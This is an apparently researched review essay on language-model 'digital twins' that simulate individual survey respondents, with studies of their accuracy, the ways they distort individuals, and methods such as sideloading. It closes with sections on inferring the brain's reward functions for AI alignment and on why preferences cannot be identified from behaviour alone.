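For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires instead of interviews and made their data public. Their 2,058 participants answered 500 questions over three rounds, then repeated 88 of them in a fourth. Each person spent about two and a half hours on the survey and was paid $37. Another 451 people finished the first round but not all four.

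The twins received the answers to 412 questions about demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They had to predict the answers to the other 88. Some of these came from classic experiments on biases in judgment, and the rest asked whether participants would buy each of 40 products at a given price.

For a yes-or-no question, a twin scored 1 if it matched the person and 0 if it didn't. For other questions the score was

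1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of possible answers

If a person chose 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the twin chose 4, the twin scored 1 − 2/4, or 50 percent. The twins averaged 71.72 percent, and the participants averaged 81.72 percent when retested. The ratio of the two, called normalized accuracy, is about 88 percent (Toubia and colleagues report 87.67 percent).

That sounds close to perfect, but random guessing scored 59.17 percent because wrong answers often earn partial credit. Its normalized accuracy is 0.72. A fairer measure is how much of the distance between guessing and the retest the twins covered:

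(71.72 − 59.17) / (81.72 − 59.17) = 0.56

The GSS scores need a similar correction. There was no partial credit, so random guessing would score about 30 percent, but always picking the most common answer to each question, without any information about the person, would score 59.3 percent. That is about 1 percentage point below the demographics-only twins. From that baseline, the interview twins closed half the gap to the participants' own consistency, and the twins with both kinds of material closed two thirds. Scores like these can also come largely from information about people in general. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that twins often reproduce average effects but reveal little about who differs from the average.

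The retest isn't an upper limit on accuracy either. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 80 percent of the time. Two of their answers will match only 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent of the time, but a twin that always predicts yes will be right 80 percent of the time. Its normalized accuracy would be 0.80/0.68, or 1.18. A score of 1 therefore doesn't mean a twin has captured everything predictable about a person.

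Some of the twins' mistakes came from the model's existing knowledge and reasoning, which hundreds of answers about a person evidently weren't enough to override. One experiment tests whether an irrelevant number influences people's guesses about how many African countries are in the United Nations. The number had no effect on the twins because 98.8 percent of them gave the correct answer, 54. In another, a vaccine has a 5 percent chance of killing the patient but protects against a flu that has a 10 percent chance of doing so. About 45 percent of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of their twins.

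### How much material, and in what form

A shorter prompt takes less computation, since the model has to process the material again for each new set of questions. Park and colleagues tested how much of the interview they needed by deleting a random 80 percent of each transcript. Accuracy on the GSS fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, so the remaining fifth provided about three quarters of the improvement over demographics. That fifth came from all parts of a two-hour conversation, however, and a 24-minute interview would probably cover fewer topics. Turning the transcripts into bullet points, which kept the facts but removed the person's way of speaking, reduced accuracy only to 68.7 percent, so the twins apparently relied almost entirely on what people said.

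The interviews directly answered only about one GSS question in ten, but they gave the model a basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work. This may be why a few facts about a person help the model predict many of their answers.

Summaries reduced accuracy more with questionnaire data. In Twin-2K-500, replacing the full answers with a summary lowered it from about 71.7 to 68.0 percent. Most other changes, such as using a different file format or asking the model to reason first, shifted it by less than 2 points.

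Kinzinger and Hartmann compared 60 ways of building twins from data collected for other purposes. They gave three open models basic demographics and up to 728 answers from each of 500 people in a long-running German household survey. The models then predicted 183 other answers from each person. The best version scored 78.8 percent on a scale with partial credit. One model scored about 65 percent with no information about the person and 76 percent with all the available information.

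They also measured individual-level correlation, or how well the twins' answers track the differences between people on a question. If every twin gives the average answer, accuracy may be decent but this correlation is zero. Going from demographics to all 728 answers raised accuracy by only 5 percentage points on average, while the correlation rose by 0.22. The first three quarters of the answers brought nearly all the gain in correlation and about four fifths of the gain in accuracy. The researchers had ranked the questions by how much people's answers varied, expecting the most varied to be most informative, but adding questions in random order worked just as well.

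When all the answers were included, showing the model the original questions and answers always gave higher accuracy than showing it a written summary, by 0.3 to 10 points. But the summary gave a higher individual-level correlation in half of those comparisons, and in every comparison that included only a quarter of the answers. A summary may draw attention to what is unusual about a person but lose the details needed for an exact answer. The better format therefore depends on whether the maker wants to get each answer nearly right or to tell people apart.

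### Organizing a person's history

A language model given a person's survey answers has to work out which ones matter for a new question. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, had a language model sort each person's Twin-2K-500 answers into three profiles. The background profile covered who the person is and what they know and believe. The decision procedure profile covered things such as whether they enjoy thinking hard and which mistakes they make on reasoning tests. The preferences profile included their budget, their attitude to risk and what they would pay for things.

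In a test on 100 people, these profiles beat the raw answers by 1.27 percentage points with one small model and 1.19 with another. Most of the gain came from the preferences profile. Adding the decision procedure did not significantly improve the results overall, and neither did letting the model speculate more freely about the person when writing the profiles.

Ye and colleagues also compared the profiles with an unstructured description of the same length. The structured version was clearly better at predicting purchases, by 2.15 and 1.38 points, but not at predicting people's biases. Purchases made up a third of the scored questions. When the researchers gave each of the 17 tasks equal weight, the overall gain over the raw answers remained significant for only one of the two models. A profile of someone's spending should help to predict their spending, so this is weak evidence for a three-part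 structure in general.

The same team went further in a study of the purchase questions alone. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, had a language model read the questions and propose six traits that might affect the answers. For each trait, it searched the person's history for relevant evidence. The researchers then measured

gain = accuracy with the evidence − accuracy without it

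on 20 people and 20 products, and kept the traits that helped. Two survived, spending restraint and a liking for distinctive brands, and they relied on only seven survey questions. The system also wrote a rule for when each trait should affect a prediction. For instance, a taste for unusual brands matters only if the product is clearly mainstream or clearly distinctive.

They tested the result on 30 new people and 20 new products, comparing its predictions with people's answers in two rounds of the survey. Accuracy rose from 57.3 to 62.3 percent in one round and from 55.8 to 62.6 percent in the other. Larger models that read the person's full history were not significantly better than the small model with seven answers, so the hundreds of other answers seem to have been mostly a distraction.

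But people repeated their own purchase decisions 85 percent of the time, and a coin flip would get half of them right, so the method still missed most of what was predictable about these people. It also requires real answers from a group of people to identify what matters. Someone who wanted to ask a twin about buying juice, forgiving a friend and voting would have to repeat the process for each kind of question, which removes much of the appeal of a twin that can answer anything.

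### Prompt, retrieval or fine-tuning

Most of these twins work by prompting. The model's weights stay the same, and all its information about the person is in the input. Prompting is simple and mistakes are easy to correct, but a prompt has a maximum length, and a lifetime of writing won't fit. With retrieval, the material is stored in a separate database, and a search program finds passages that seem relevant to each question and adds them to the prompt. The database can be any size, but the search can easily miss passages that are relevant in less obvious ways, such as one about a childhood illness that would help explain an opinion on taxes.

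Fine-tuning puts the information into the model's weights. The evidence on whether this works better than prompting is mixed. A preliminary attempt with 500 training examples from Twin-2K-500 scored 69.6 percent, about 2 points below prompting. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 27 billion parameters that scored 75.2 percent on the GSS, compared with 72.8 percent for prompting the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5. But in both cases the training data came from many participants, so the models could learn how people's histories relate to their answers, and they still needed each person's history in the prompt. Park and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks that weren't in its training data.

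Another approach is to fine-tune a model on one person's own words, which is closer to teaching it how that person speaks. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1-mini on individuals' conversations, with special markers for timing and rhythm, to imitate how each of them spoke. Gwern's essay *guardian angel* (2026) argues that prompting a model with fixed weights will never produce a useful AI dedicated to a single person, and proposes updating the weights continually instead. This proposal has no scores yet to compare with those of the prompted twins.

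### Copying one person from a lifetime of text

Some people have tried to build a much fuller copy of a single person. *Sideloading* (Turchin, 2024) describes building a model of a living person from written facts and repeatedly correcting it with that person's help. The name comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*. Unlike the reconstructive uploading that Chalmers described, sideloading doesn't require a superintelligence, and the person being modeled is available to point out mistakes.

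Turchin first modeled himself. The model's prompt contains general instructions and a file of core facts, ranked by how well they predict behavior. A person's nationality and native language rank near the top. Minor memories, such as the name of an old schoolteacher, belong in a second file of long-term memories, which the model searches when necessary. Putting a minor memory among the core facts makes the twin mention it too often. A third file contains chat logs, which the model uses to imitate the person's style. When the twin gets something wrong, the person adds a correction, which can be a fact or an instruction such as "be less rude".

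The facts file came to about 300,000 tokens and the memory file, mostly 15 years of diaries, to about 800,000. Many models at the time could take only 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, which left room for a shortened facts file and no memories. After about a month of work, Turchin estimated that the twin got 70 percent of facts right, captured 20 percent of the "vibe", and had almost no original insights. These are Turchin's own impressions, and nobody else could check most of them. In one sample conversation, the twin falsely claimed that Turchin had been thinking about the risks of AI since the 1990s.

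*Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* (2026) describes a later twin, of a Russian scientist who died in 2022 and so could not correct it. It was made with his mother's help from about 4,000 pages of private messages, publications and memories. The twin runs as an agent that keeps a record of its conversations and restarts itself every half hour to plan what to do next. At first it kept planning to finish an article even after people told it the article had been published, because its archive still described the article as unfinished. It now has a separate list of current facts, which it updates after each conversation and reads before anything else.

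Running the twin costs $110 to $120 a month, including the pictures it generates, and someone has to correct its errors every day. The twin often forgets things and keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished doctorate. A close friend said that it conveyed his style, slang and interests very accurately, while other people reacted badly, mostly because of their religious beliefs or their views about consciousness. The friend's opinion is the project's best evidence of accuracy, but style, slang and interests are what language models imitate most easily. Kiriluk never kept a diary, so the archive contains few of the thoughts he kept to himself.

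A stricter test would be possible even for someone who has died. The maker could leave some of the person's letters out of the archive, give the twin the letters that prompted them, and compare its replies with the real ones. *InterviewSim* (2026) does something similar, scoring simulated people on whether their answers match what the real person said in parts of an interview withheld from the model. Normalized accuracy still couldn't be calculated, because nobody can ask Kiriluk the same question twice.

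## How closely twins match the individuals they copy

Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question and 80 say yes. A model that answers yes for everyone is right 80 percent of the time without using any information about the individuals. A second model answers no for 30 people, 15 of whom said no. It is wrong about the other 15 and about the 5 remaining people who said no, so it is also right 80 percent of the time, even though it identified three quarters of the people who disagreed with the majority.

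Individual-level correlation separates them. For a single question, it is

*r* = Σ(*p* − *p̄*)(*t* − *t̄*) / √[Σ(*p* − *p̄*)² × Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²]

Here *p* is a person's answer, *t* is their twin's answer, *p̄* and *t̄* are the averages, and the sums run over everyone who answered. The second model scores 0.49. The first scores 0, because its answers never differ from their own average. (Strictly, the formula gives 0/0, which researchers count as 0.)

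Correlation also has a weakness, because it ignores errors that shift every answer by the same amount. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two people of similar backgrounds. Asked how much they feel a lack of control, on a scale from 1 to 7, one answers 2 and the other 4. Twins given only their demographics might both answer 3, while twins given more information might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs of twins are off by one point on average, but the second pair reproduces the exact difference between the two people, so the correlation rises from 0 to 1. A researcher could use the second pair to find out who feels less in control, but not how strongly either person feels it.

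The correlation also depends on what researchers compare. If they compare one person with one twin across many questions, even a model of people in general will score well, because nearly everyone would rate good health above traffic jams. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated correlations both across questions and across people on the same question, for twins that ran on six different models and used the Twin-2K-500 answers. The correlations across questions were medium to large. Most of those across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

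### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2026) invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies and put the same questions to their twins. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with the person's full Twin-2K-500 history, about 128,000 characters of text. The studies covered hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods, misinformation and taxes, among other topics. The 1,784 people who took part completed an average of seven or eight studies each, and the researchers preregistered 164 outcomes.

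| What the model received | Accuracy | Individual-level correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy score gives partial credit for near misses, which is why random answers do so well. Hundreds of answers about a person raised it by only 0.002 over demographics, a difference that could easily be chance. They did help to tell people apart, since the correlation rose by about a third. But a correlation of 0.197 means that the twins' answers account for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. (The model with no personal data scores above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

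Results for individual outcomes varied widely around the average. For the question about lack of control, the full history raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Correlations tended to be higher for outcomes that involved reasoning, personality or people's dealings with technology, and lower for politics and for questions where one answer looks more respectable than the others.

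The twins weren't especially good at predicting group averages either. Their average answer to a question typically differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculated that a researcher could estimate the human average about as well by asking ten people.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then described five patterns in the errors. One is that twins are too similar to one another, with answers that varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.252 from its person's answer, but by only 0.175 from the answer of the model with no personal data.

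The second distortion is stereotyping. The gap between full twins and demographics-only twins was smaller still, at 0.132, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins rely heavily on demographics. These distances are weaker evidence than they appear, because all the simulated answers come from the same model and share its tendencies, whereas human answers include random variation that no twin could match. Even an excellent twin might therefore be closer to another simulation than to its person. In a more direct example, from a study of fees and surcharges, conservatives supported price regulation less than liberals did among both people and twins, but the twins exaggerated how strongly liberals supported it.

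The third is unequal accuracy. Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. That would be a serious problem for anyone using twins to learn what poorer or less educated people think. The finding about moderates may partly reflect how accuracy was measured. If moderates tend to answer near the middle of the scale, any model that also stays near the middle will score well on them.

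Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people, about 870 words each on average, and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. They then compared the trait scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with each person's real scores. GPT-4's error on openness was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large earlier survey. But its error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the most open quarter. GPT-4 apparently scored nearly everyone as fairly open, which was accurate for most people in this sample.

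In some cases, models given no posts did as well as models given posts. Di Cursi and colleagues used old models and short texts, so newer twins might do better. But Zhang and Ma tested recent models and found the same bias toward the average on every task. Some of this bias is unavoidable, since a forecaster who knows little about someone should guess near the average. It most affects people with unusual traits, whose individual copies would differ most from a generic one.

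The fourth distortion is a consistent slant in the twins' opinions. Compared with the participants, the twins were more trusting of other people, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, more accepting of hiring algorithms, and less bothered by targeted advertising. Peng and colleagues suspect these views come from the underlying model's training.

Finally, twins know too much and are too rational. In the study of fees, they answered the factual questions almost perfectly, unlike the people they copied. The real participants also showed the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior version of one option makes people more likely to choose the better version, but their twins did not.

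In a well-known experiment on organ donation, people were more likely to be donors if that was the default. When Peng and colleagues repeated it, the default had no effect on the participants but a strong effect on their twins. The twins seem to have reproduced the published finding instead of predicting what these people would do. In a less familiar experiment on green energy, the default affected the participants but not the twins. Researchers who tested twins only on famous experiments could easily have concluded that twins share human biases.

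The rationality problem varies by model. Zhang and Ma tested for 16 effects that Toubia and colleagues had found in the Twin-2K-500 participants. One model reproduced only 5, while DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11. On the vaccine question, about 45 percent of people refused the vaccine, compared with 0.2 to 9.4 percent of twins across the five models with reported rates. Because these are classic experiments, it is hard to tell whether DeepSeek V4-Flash is better at imitating human errors or at recognizing the tests.

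### Worse than guessing the average

In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026), the researchers compared models with a very simple rival. For each question, it predicts that everyone will give the average of other people's answers. It beat the models in all four datasets they examined:

| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Average answer's accuracy | Share of individual differences the model explained |
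|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 US election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, Socrates | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The rival method has an advantage because it draws on other people's survey answers. It can't predict anything until those answers are collected, while a twin can answer a question nobody has been asked. But the comparison shows that a model can score over 70 percent and still do no better than a guess that ignores the individual.

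The last column shows how well the twins predicted each person's deviation from a question's average answer. If the average is 4 and someone answers 6, the deviation is 2. Ahn and colleagues calculated the squared correlation between the real and predicted deviations. When the researchers randomly reassigned the predictions for Peng and colleagues' studies to other participants, the squared correlation fell from 4.4 percent to at most 0.04 percent. The twins therefore did contain information about the individuals they copied, though not much.

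The twins' low scores could have been due to inconsistency in people's own answers. To check, Ahn and colleagues used the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500, usually answered about four weeks apart. They found that 61 percent of the variation in how people deviated from the typical answer was stable. General tendencies, such as choosing high numbers, accounted for 6 percentage points. Reactions to particular questions, such as liking jazz more than most people do and cilantro less, accounted for the other 55. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part. The person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent of it, so most of it was predictable in principle.

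Some of the missing information seems to be absent from the survey histories, and the models seem to be failing to use some of what is there. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the same histories, together with other people's answers to the question it had to predict. It explained 9 percent of the individual differences in the new studies and 15 percent in Twin-2K-500, which is two to three times as much as the twins explained but still far below 61 percent. Peng and colleagues found something similar with another conventional method, whose correlation stayed below 0.29 even after training on 650 people's answers to the same question. The twins matched that method when it was trained on about 180 people's answers, even though they had none.

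These low correlations limit how many participants twins could replace. Even with an unlimited supply of twins, a researcher could replace at most a share of roughly *ρ*² of the participants, where *ρ* is the correlation between twins and people within each condition of an experiment. In their study of when twins can reduce human measurement, Wang and colleagues calculated *ρ* for 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. The median was 0.028, at which twins could replace fewer than one participant in a thousand. The highest was 0.26, at which they could replace at most about 67 in a thousand.

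One of these experiments tested whether describing the same outcomes as gains or losses changes people's choices. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in their twins, so by that measure the twins copied the group fairly well. But the correlation between individuals and their twins was only 0.003, which means the twins were essentially no help in predicting who in each condition would choose differently from the rest.

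### Predicting a change of mind

A copy of someone should also predict how they would respond to new information. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 54 people. A chatbot interviewed each person about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning, and kept asking about the reasons for their opinions. The models were given the interviews and two tasks. The first was to infer beliefs, such as whether a person thought that more reliable technology would increase support for cameras. The second was to predict how the person's opinion would change in a new situation, for example if footage were kept for only two days.

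| | Current beliefs | Opinions in new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Best model | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| Same people two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

When predicting people's current beliefs, the best models closed 62 percent of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency on a retest. In new situations, they closed only 38 percent, even though a prediction counted as correct if it was within two points on a ten-point scale or one point on a five-point scale. The figures for human consistency are approximate because they come from only 13 people who passed a check after the retest. Participants also reported how they thought their opinions would change, which may differ from how they would actually change.

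The models' most common mistake was predicting that an opinion would stay the same. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly identified whether an opinion had changed only 49 percent of the time, but it identified the direction of a change correctly 89 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o by giving it a person's interview on one topic and asking about another. Its accuracy on current beliefs fell from 74.7 to 58.6 percent, about the same as with demographics alone (58.5 percent). In new situations, it fell from 63.1 to 44.6 percent, compared with 39.8 percent for demographics alone. Choosing the most common answer scored higher in both cases. The model could use what people said about cameras to predict their other views on cameras, but it learned little about their thinking that helped it predict their views on zoning. A friend might also do badly on this test, since the researchers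 didn't establish how consistently people reason across the three topics.

### Why the founding studies scored higher

Toubia and colleagues reported a normalized accuracy of 88 percent for Twin-2K-500, while Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.197 with twins built from the same people's answers. The results differ mainly because the studies used different measures. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the first test, the twins reached 89 percent of the participants' test-retest accuracy, while predicting the average answer for everyone reached 93 percent.

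Park and colleagues' interview twins are stronger evidence that twins can match individuals. With the newest model, they beat the most common answer on the General Social Survey by about 10 points, and that lead has to come from information about the individuals. Some of the study's other results depend on the measure. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues calculated correlations across questions for each participant, which gives much higher numbers.

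The most likely explanation is that the interviews were more closely related to the questions. Someone who talks for two hours about their life will usually mention their work, family and religion, all of which the General Social Survey covers. Results from other twins fit this explanation. Kinzinger and Hartmann report the highest individual-level correlation among these studies, up to 0.59, for twins that predicted some answers in a German household survey from other answers in the same survey. Answers about a person's job, home and finances are closely connected, so each one narrows down several others. By contrast, Peng and colleagues' twins had to predict opinions about luxury goods from personality tests.

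Twin-2K-500 provides similar evidence. On ten questions about which policies people supported, the twins' predictions captured 13.4 percentage points of the individual variation through people's question-specific reactions. On 29 other questions, they captured only 0.4 points, although people's reactions were about equally stable in both sets. The histories included each person's party and political ideology, which would help much more with policy questions than with probability puzzles. In Peng and colleagues' new studies, however, politics was one of the twins' weaker areas.

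### Richer interviews, stronger models and fine-tuning

Twins improve when the model has more information about the person. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the share of individual differences that the model explained rose from 0.1 percent with no personal data to 2.2 percent with demographics and 4.4 percent with the full history. Park and colleagues' results also favor rich material. Defenders of twins can argue that the disappointing results come from surveys, and that interviews contain more of what makes a person distinctive, though surveys did about as well as interviews in Park and colleagues' results. Peng and colleagues noted that the interview data weren't public, which makes it difficult for other researchers to calculate individual-level correlations for the interview-based twins.

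However, the relevance of the data seems to matter more than the amount. When Zhang and Ma had twins predict personality scores, the records most closely related to personality worked nearly as well as the person's full set of records. Longer interviews in HugAgent did not noticeably improve predictions about new situations, and adding more Facebook posts did not reliably help in Di Cursi and colleagues' study. A longer interview is useful if it covers more of the topics the twin will be asked about.

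The evidence on whether stronger models make more accurate twins is mixed. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and two versions of Gemini, and none significantly outperformed GPT-4.1. Having GPT-4.1 give its most likely answer instead of sampling at random raised the correlation to 0.232. Wang and colleagues tested newer models on questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where a person's party should be a strong clue. The average correlation was 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and 0.19 for the older GPT-4.1-mini. It rose from 0.02 to 0.11 between two versions of Llama and fell slightly between two versions of Qwen.

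The defenders' best evidence is Park and colleagues' rerun of their study with Claude Opus 5.5. Accuracy rose by almost 4 points for the interview twins and by less than 2 for the demographics-only twins, so the newer model must have made better use of the interviews. Peng and colleagues' studies would be worth repeating with models of that strength. But even a better model can't use information that isn't in the person's history, and results from the conventional methods suggest that a survey history contains only part of what is needed.

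Fine-tuning has the weakest support as a way of copying individuals. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, this raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, which made them look more human as a group. But the variation mostly didn't match the participants'. The twins' average answers ended up further from the real averages, and the amount of question-specific variation they captured fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points. For a fine-tuned model in Twin-2K-500, that amount fell from 5.7 to 0.5 points.

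Peng and colleagues also tried building twins on the fine-tuned model Centaur. It was more accurate than the Llama model it came from, but less accurate than GPT-4.1. Personal information improved the correlation for both Centaur and Llama. The test didn't suit Centaur very well, because it had to fill in whole surveys instead of predicting one choice at a time. The researchers also had to give it a summary of each person, because the full history was too long for it to handle well.

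Park and colleagues got a higher score from fine-tuning than from prompting, so fine-tuning can work when the training answers are close enough to the test. But after ordinary fine-tuning, Socrates explained 7.6 percent of individual differences in the experiments it had trained on and only 0.7 percent in new ones. A version trained to prefer people's real answers explained 1.8 percent in the new experiments, the same as GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training.

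## Inferring the brain's own reward functions

Researchers could also use brain and behavioral data to find out what a brain learns to seek and avoid, then train an AI to seek and avoid the same things rather than copy anyone's behavior. Mineault and colleagues propose this partly because goals may carry over to new situations better than copied behavior does. Researchers could also choose which goals to pass on, leaving out aggression and the pursuit of power.

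A loss function measures the error that training is meant to reduce, and a reward function gives the score that reinforcement learning is meant to increase. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, to show how much depends on the reward function, a small piece of code. AlphaZero received +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and if the two numbers had been swapped, it would have become extremely good at losing.

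### Three ways to look for the brain's goals

One method is to train networks on different tasks and see which network's internal activity best predicts the brain's. This has worked well for finding broad similarities. For example, networks trained to recognize objects resemble the visual cortex more than older computer vision programs do. But the method is poor at telling loss functions apart. Mineault and colleagues found that scores on nine visual datasets in Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to the brain, had barely changed in six years.

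A network can predict brain activity well even if it was trained on a task the brain never learned. In people listening to podcasts, a model trained to translate German into English predicted brain activity as well as a model trained to predict the next word. The listeners spoke only English, so their brains had presumably not learned to translate German. Both models predicted well because their tasks require features of language that the brain also uses. Mineault and colleagues recommend testing networks on stimuli chosen to make their predictions differ, and trying a much wider range of loss functions.

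Another method is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would explain a person's behavior. Mineault and colleagues want to combine it with brain recordings, whereas most existing studies infer the rewards from behavior alone and compare them with brain activity afterwards. The method works only when there are few possible situations. Research on reward in people also relies heavily on simple gambling tasks, such as choosing between two slot machines, which reveal little about why someone looks after a sick parent.

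The remaining method is to compare species. Some drives, such as hunger and parental care, are very old and common to many animals. If two related species differ in a social drive, the circuits that produce it should differ too. To use this method, researchers need some idea of where in the brain to look.

### A hardwired teacher

Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, has a theory about where the brain's reward functions are. The theory divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. By Byrnes's rough estimate, it makes up about 96 percent of the brain, and it starts out with almost no knowledge. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify most of its circuits, which produce reflexes and send the rest of the brain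 rewards and other training signals.

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who suggested in 2016 that evolution had built many specialized training signals into the brain, defends the theory in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. Squirrels and humans have similar learning machinery. On this view, squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other because their steering subsystems reward different things.

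The theory has to explain how a hardwired circuit can respond to something learned. Marblestone gives the example of feeling shame after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. The shame depends on the steering subsystem, but no gene could specify which neurons will come to represent "scientist". Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of circuits called Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one of the steering subsystem's signals.

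Laughter is one of the best-developed examples. When someone tickles a baby, an innate circuit detects signs of mild danger in an otherwise safe situation and triggers laughter. A Thought Assessor receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and strengthens its connections to those that help predict the laughter. Years later, an awkward remark at dinner activates some of the same neurons. The Thought Assessor predicts laughter, and the steering subsystem can act on that prediction without representing dinners or remarks.

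*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) offers evidence from recent atlases of the mouse brain. The cortex has far more neurons than the hypothalamus and brainstem, but they are much less varied, and a larger cortex mostly contains more copies of the same cells. Variety is greatest in deep regions, where evolution seems to have built many separate circuits for separate purposes. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells there can cause thirst, itching or the apparent experience of being isolated. In people, stimulating these regions has produced despair and shame.

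These findings fit the theory but don't confirm its most important part. The deep regions would need many kinds of cells even if they had no role in social rewards, because they also control reflexes, and swallowing alone requires precise coordination of dozens of muscles. Chen and Macosko also credit Byrnes with inspiring their division of the brain, so they didn't arrive at it independently. The evidence for particular drives is better. Marblestone cites a study that identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated mice seek company, but describes the theory as far from validated in its details.

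### Mapping the steering circuits

In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Marblestone and Payne propose a way to test and refine it. A new organization would spend five years and $150 million producing complete connectomes of five brains. Two would come from laboratory mice, one male and one female. The others would come from a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs; a tree shrew, which is highly territorial; and a naked mole-rat, which lives in unusually cooperative colonies. They estimate that better microscopes, chemistry and software could soon cut the cost of a mouse connectome from around $1 billion to about $30 million.

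The maps would show which parts of the learning subsystem send signals to the dopamine neurons and which steering circuits the species share, which would help researchers choose circuits to record from and stimulate. But a vole differs from a mouse in many ways besides its loyalty to a mate, and one brain can't show which differences are typical of its species. A wiring diagram also doesn't reveal by itself what the circuits do, as is the case for the worm *C. elegans*. Marblestone and Payne asked Congress to fund the project, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

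### When opposite goals produce the same choices

In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that many reward functions can explain the same behavior, even if the record of it is complete and the agent never makes a mistake. Someone who walks to a café every morning might want the coffee or the company. An experimenter could find out by moving the coffee machine next door and seeing where the person goes. If the agent were perfectly rational, enough experiments of this kind would leave only uncertainty that doesn't affect its choices, such as whether all the rewards should be doubled.

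However, people are not perfectly rational, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this makes the problem much worse. They model a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into behavior and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Observers see only the resulting behavior, *p*(*R*).

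Suppose someone who can have cake or an apple always takes the cake. At least three combinations fit:

| Reward for cake | Reward for apple | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the option with the higher reward | Cake |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the option with the lower reward | Cake |
| 0 | 0 | Picks cake whatever the rewards are | Cake |

An AI meant to help this person should serve cake if the first row is right and the apple if the second is right. If the third is right, it need not serve either. Watching more choices won't show which row is right, because a planner that always picks the worst option under reversed rewards makes the same choices as one that always picks the best option under the original rewards.

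The same thing happens if the person is inconsistent. A common model gives the probability of choosing cake as

*P*(cake) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β(*R*_cake − *R*_apple)))

where β measures how strongly rewards influence choices. If the person takes cake 88 percent of the time, β multiplied by the difference in rewards must be about 2. That could mean that β is 2 and cake is better by 1, or that β is −2 and cake is worse by 1. More data would make the 88 percent more precise without ruling out either explanation. Researchers normally assume that β is positive. That is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the data.

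Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce each explanation. Reversing both the rewards and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so the opposite goals are almost as simple as the real ones. The explanation in the table's last row is simpler still. Any correct program has to reproduce the person's behavior, and this one does little else. A realistic account of someone's values, habits and biases would be longer, so a preference for simplicity can favor the wrong answer. (The length of a program depends on the programming language, and this part of the argument assumes a reasonable one.)

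Their argument assumes that the observer knows exactly how the person would behave in every situation, so it also applies to a flawless language-model twin. The twin could predict every answer without showing which answers expressed the person's goals and which were mistakes.

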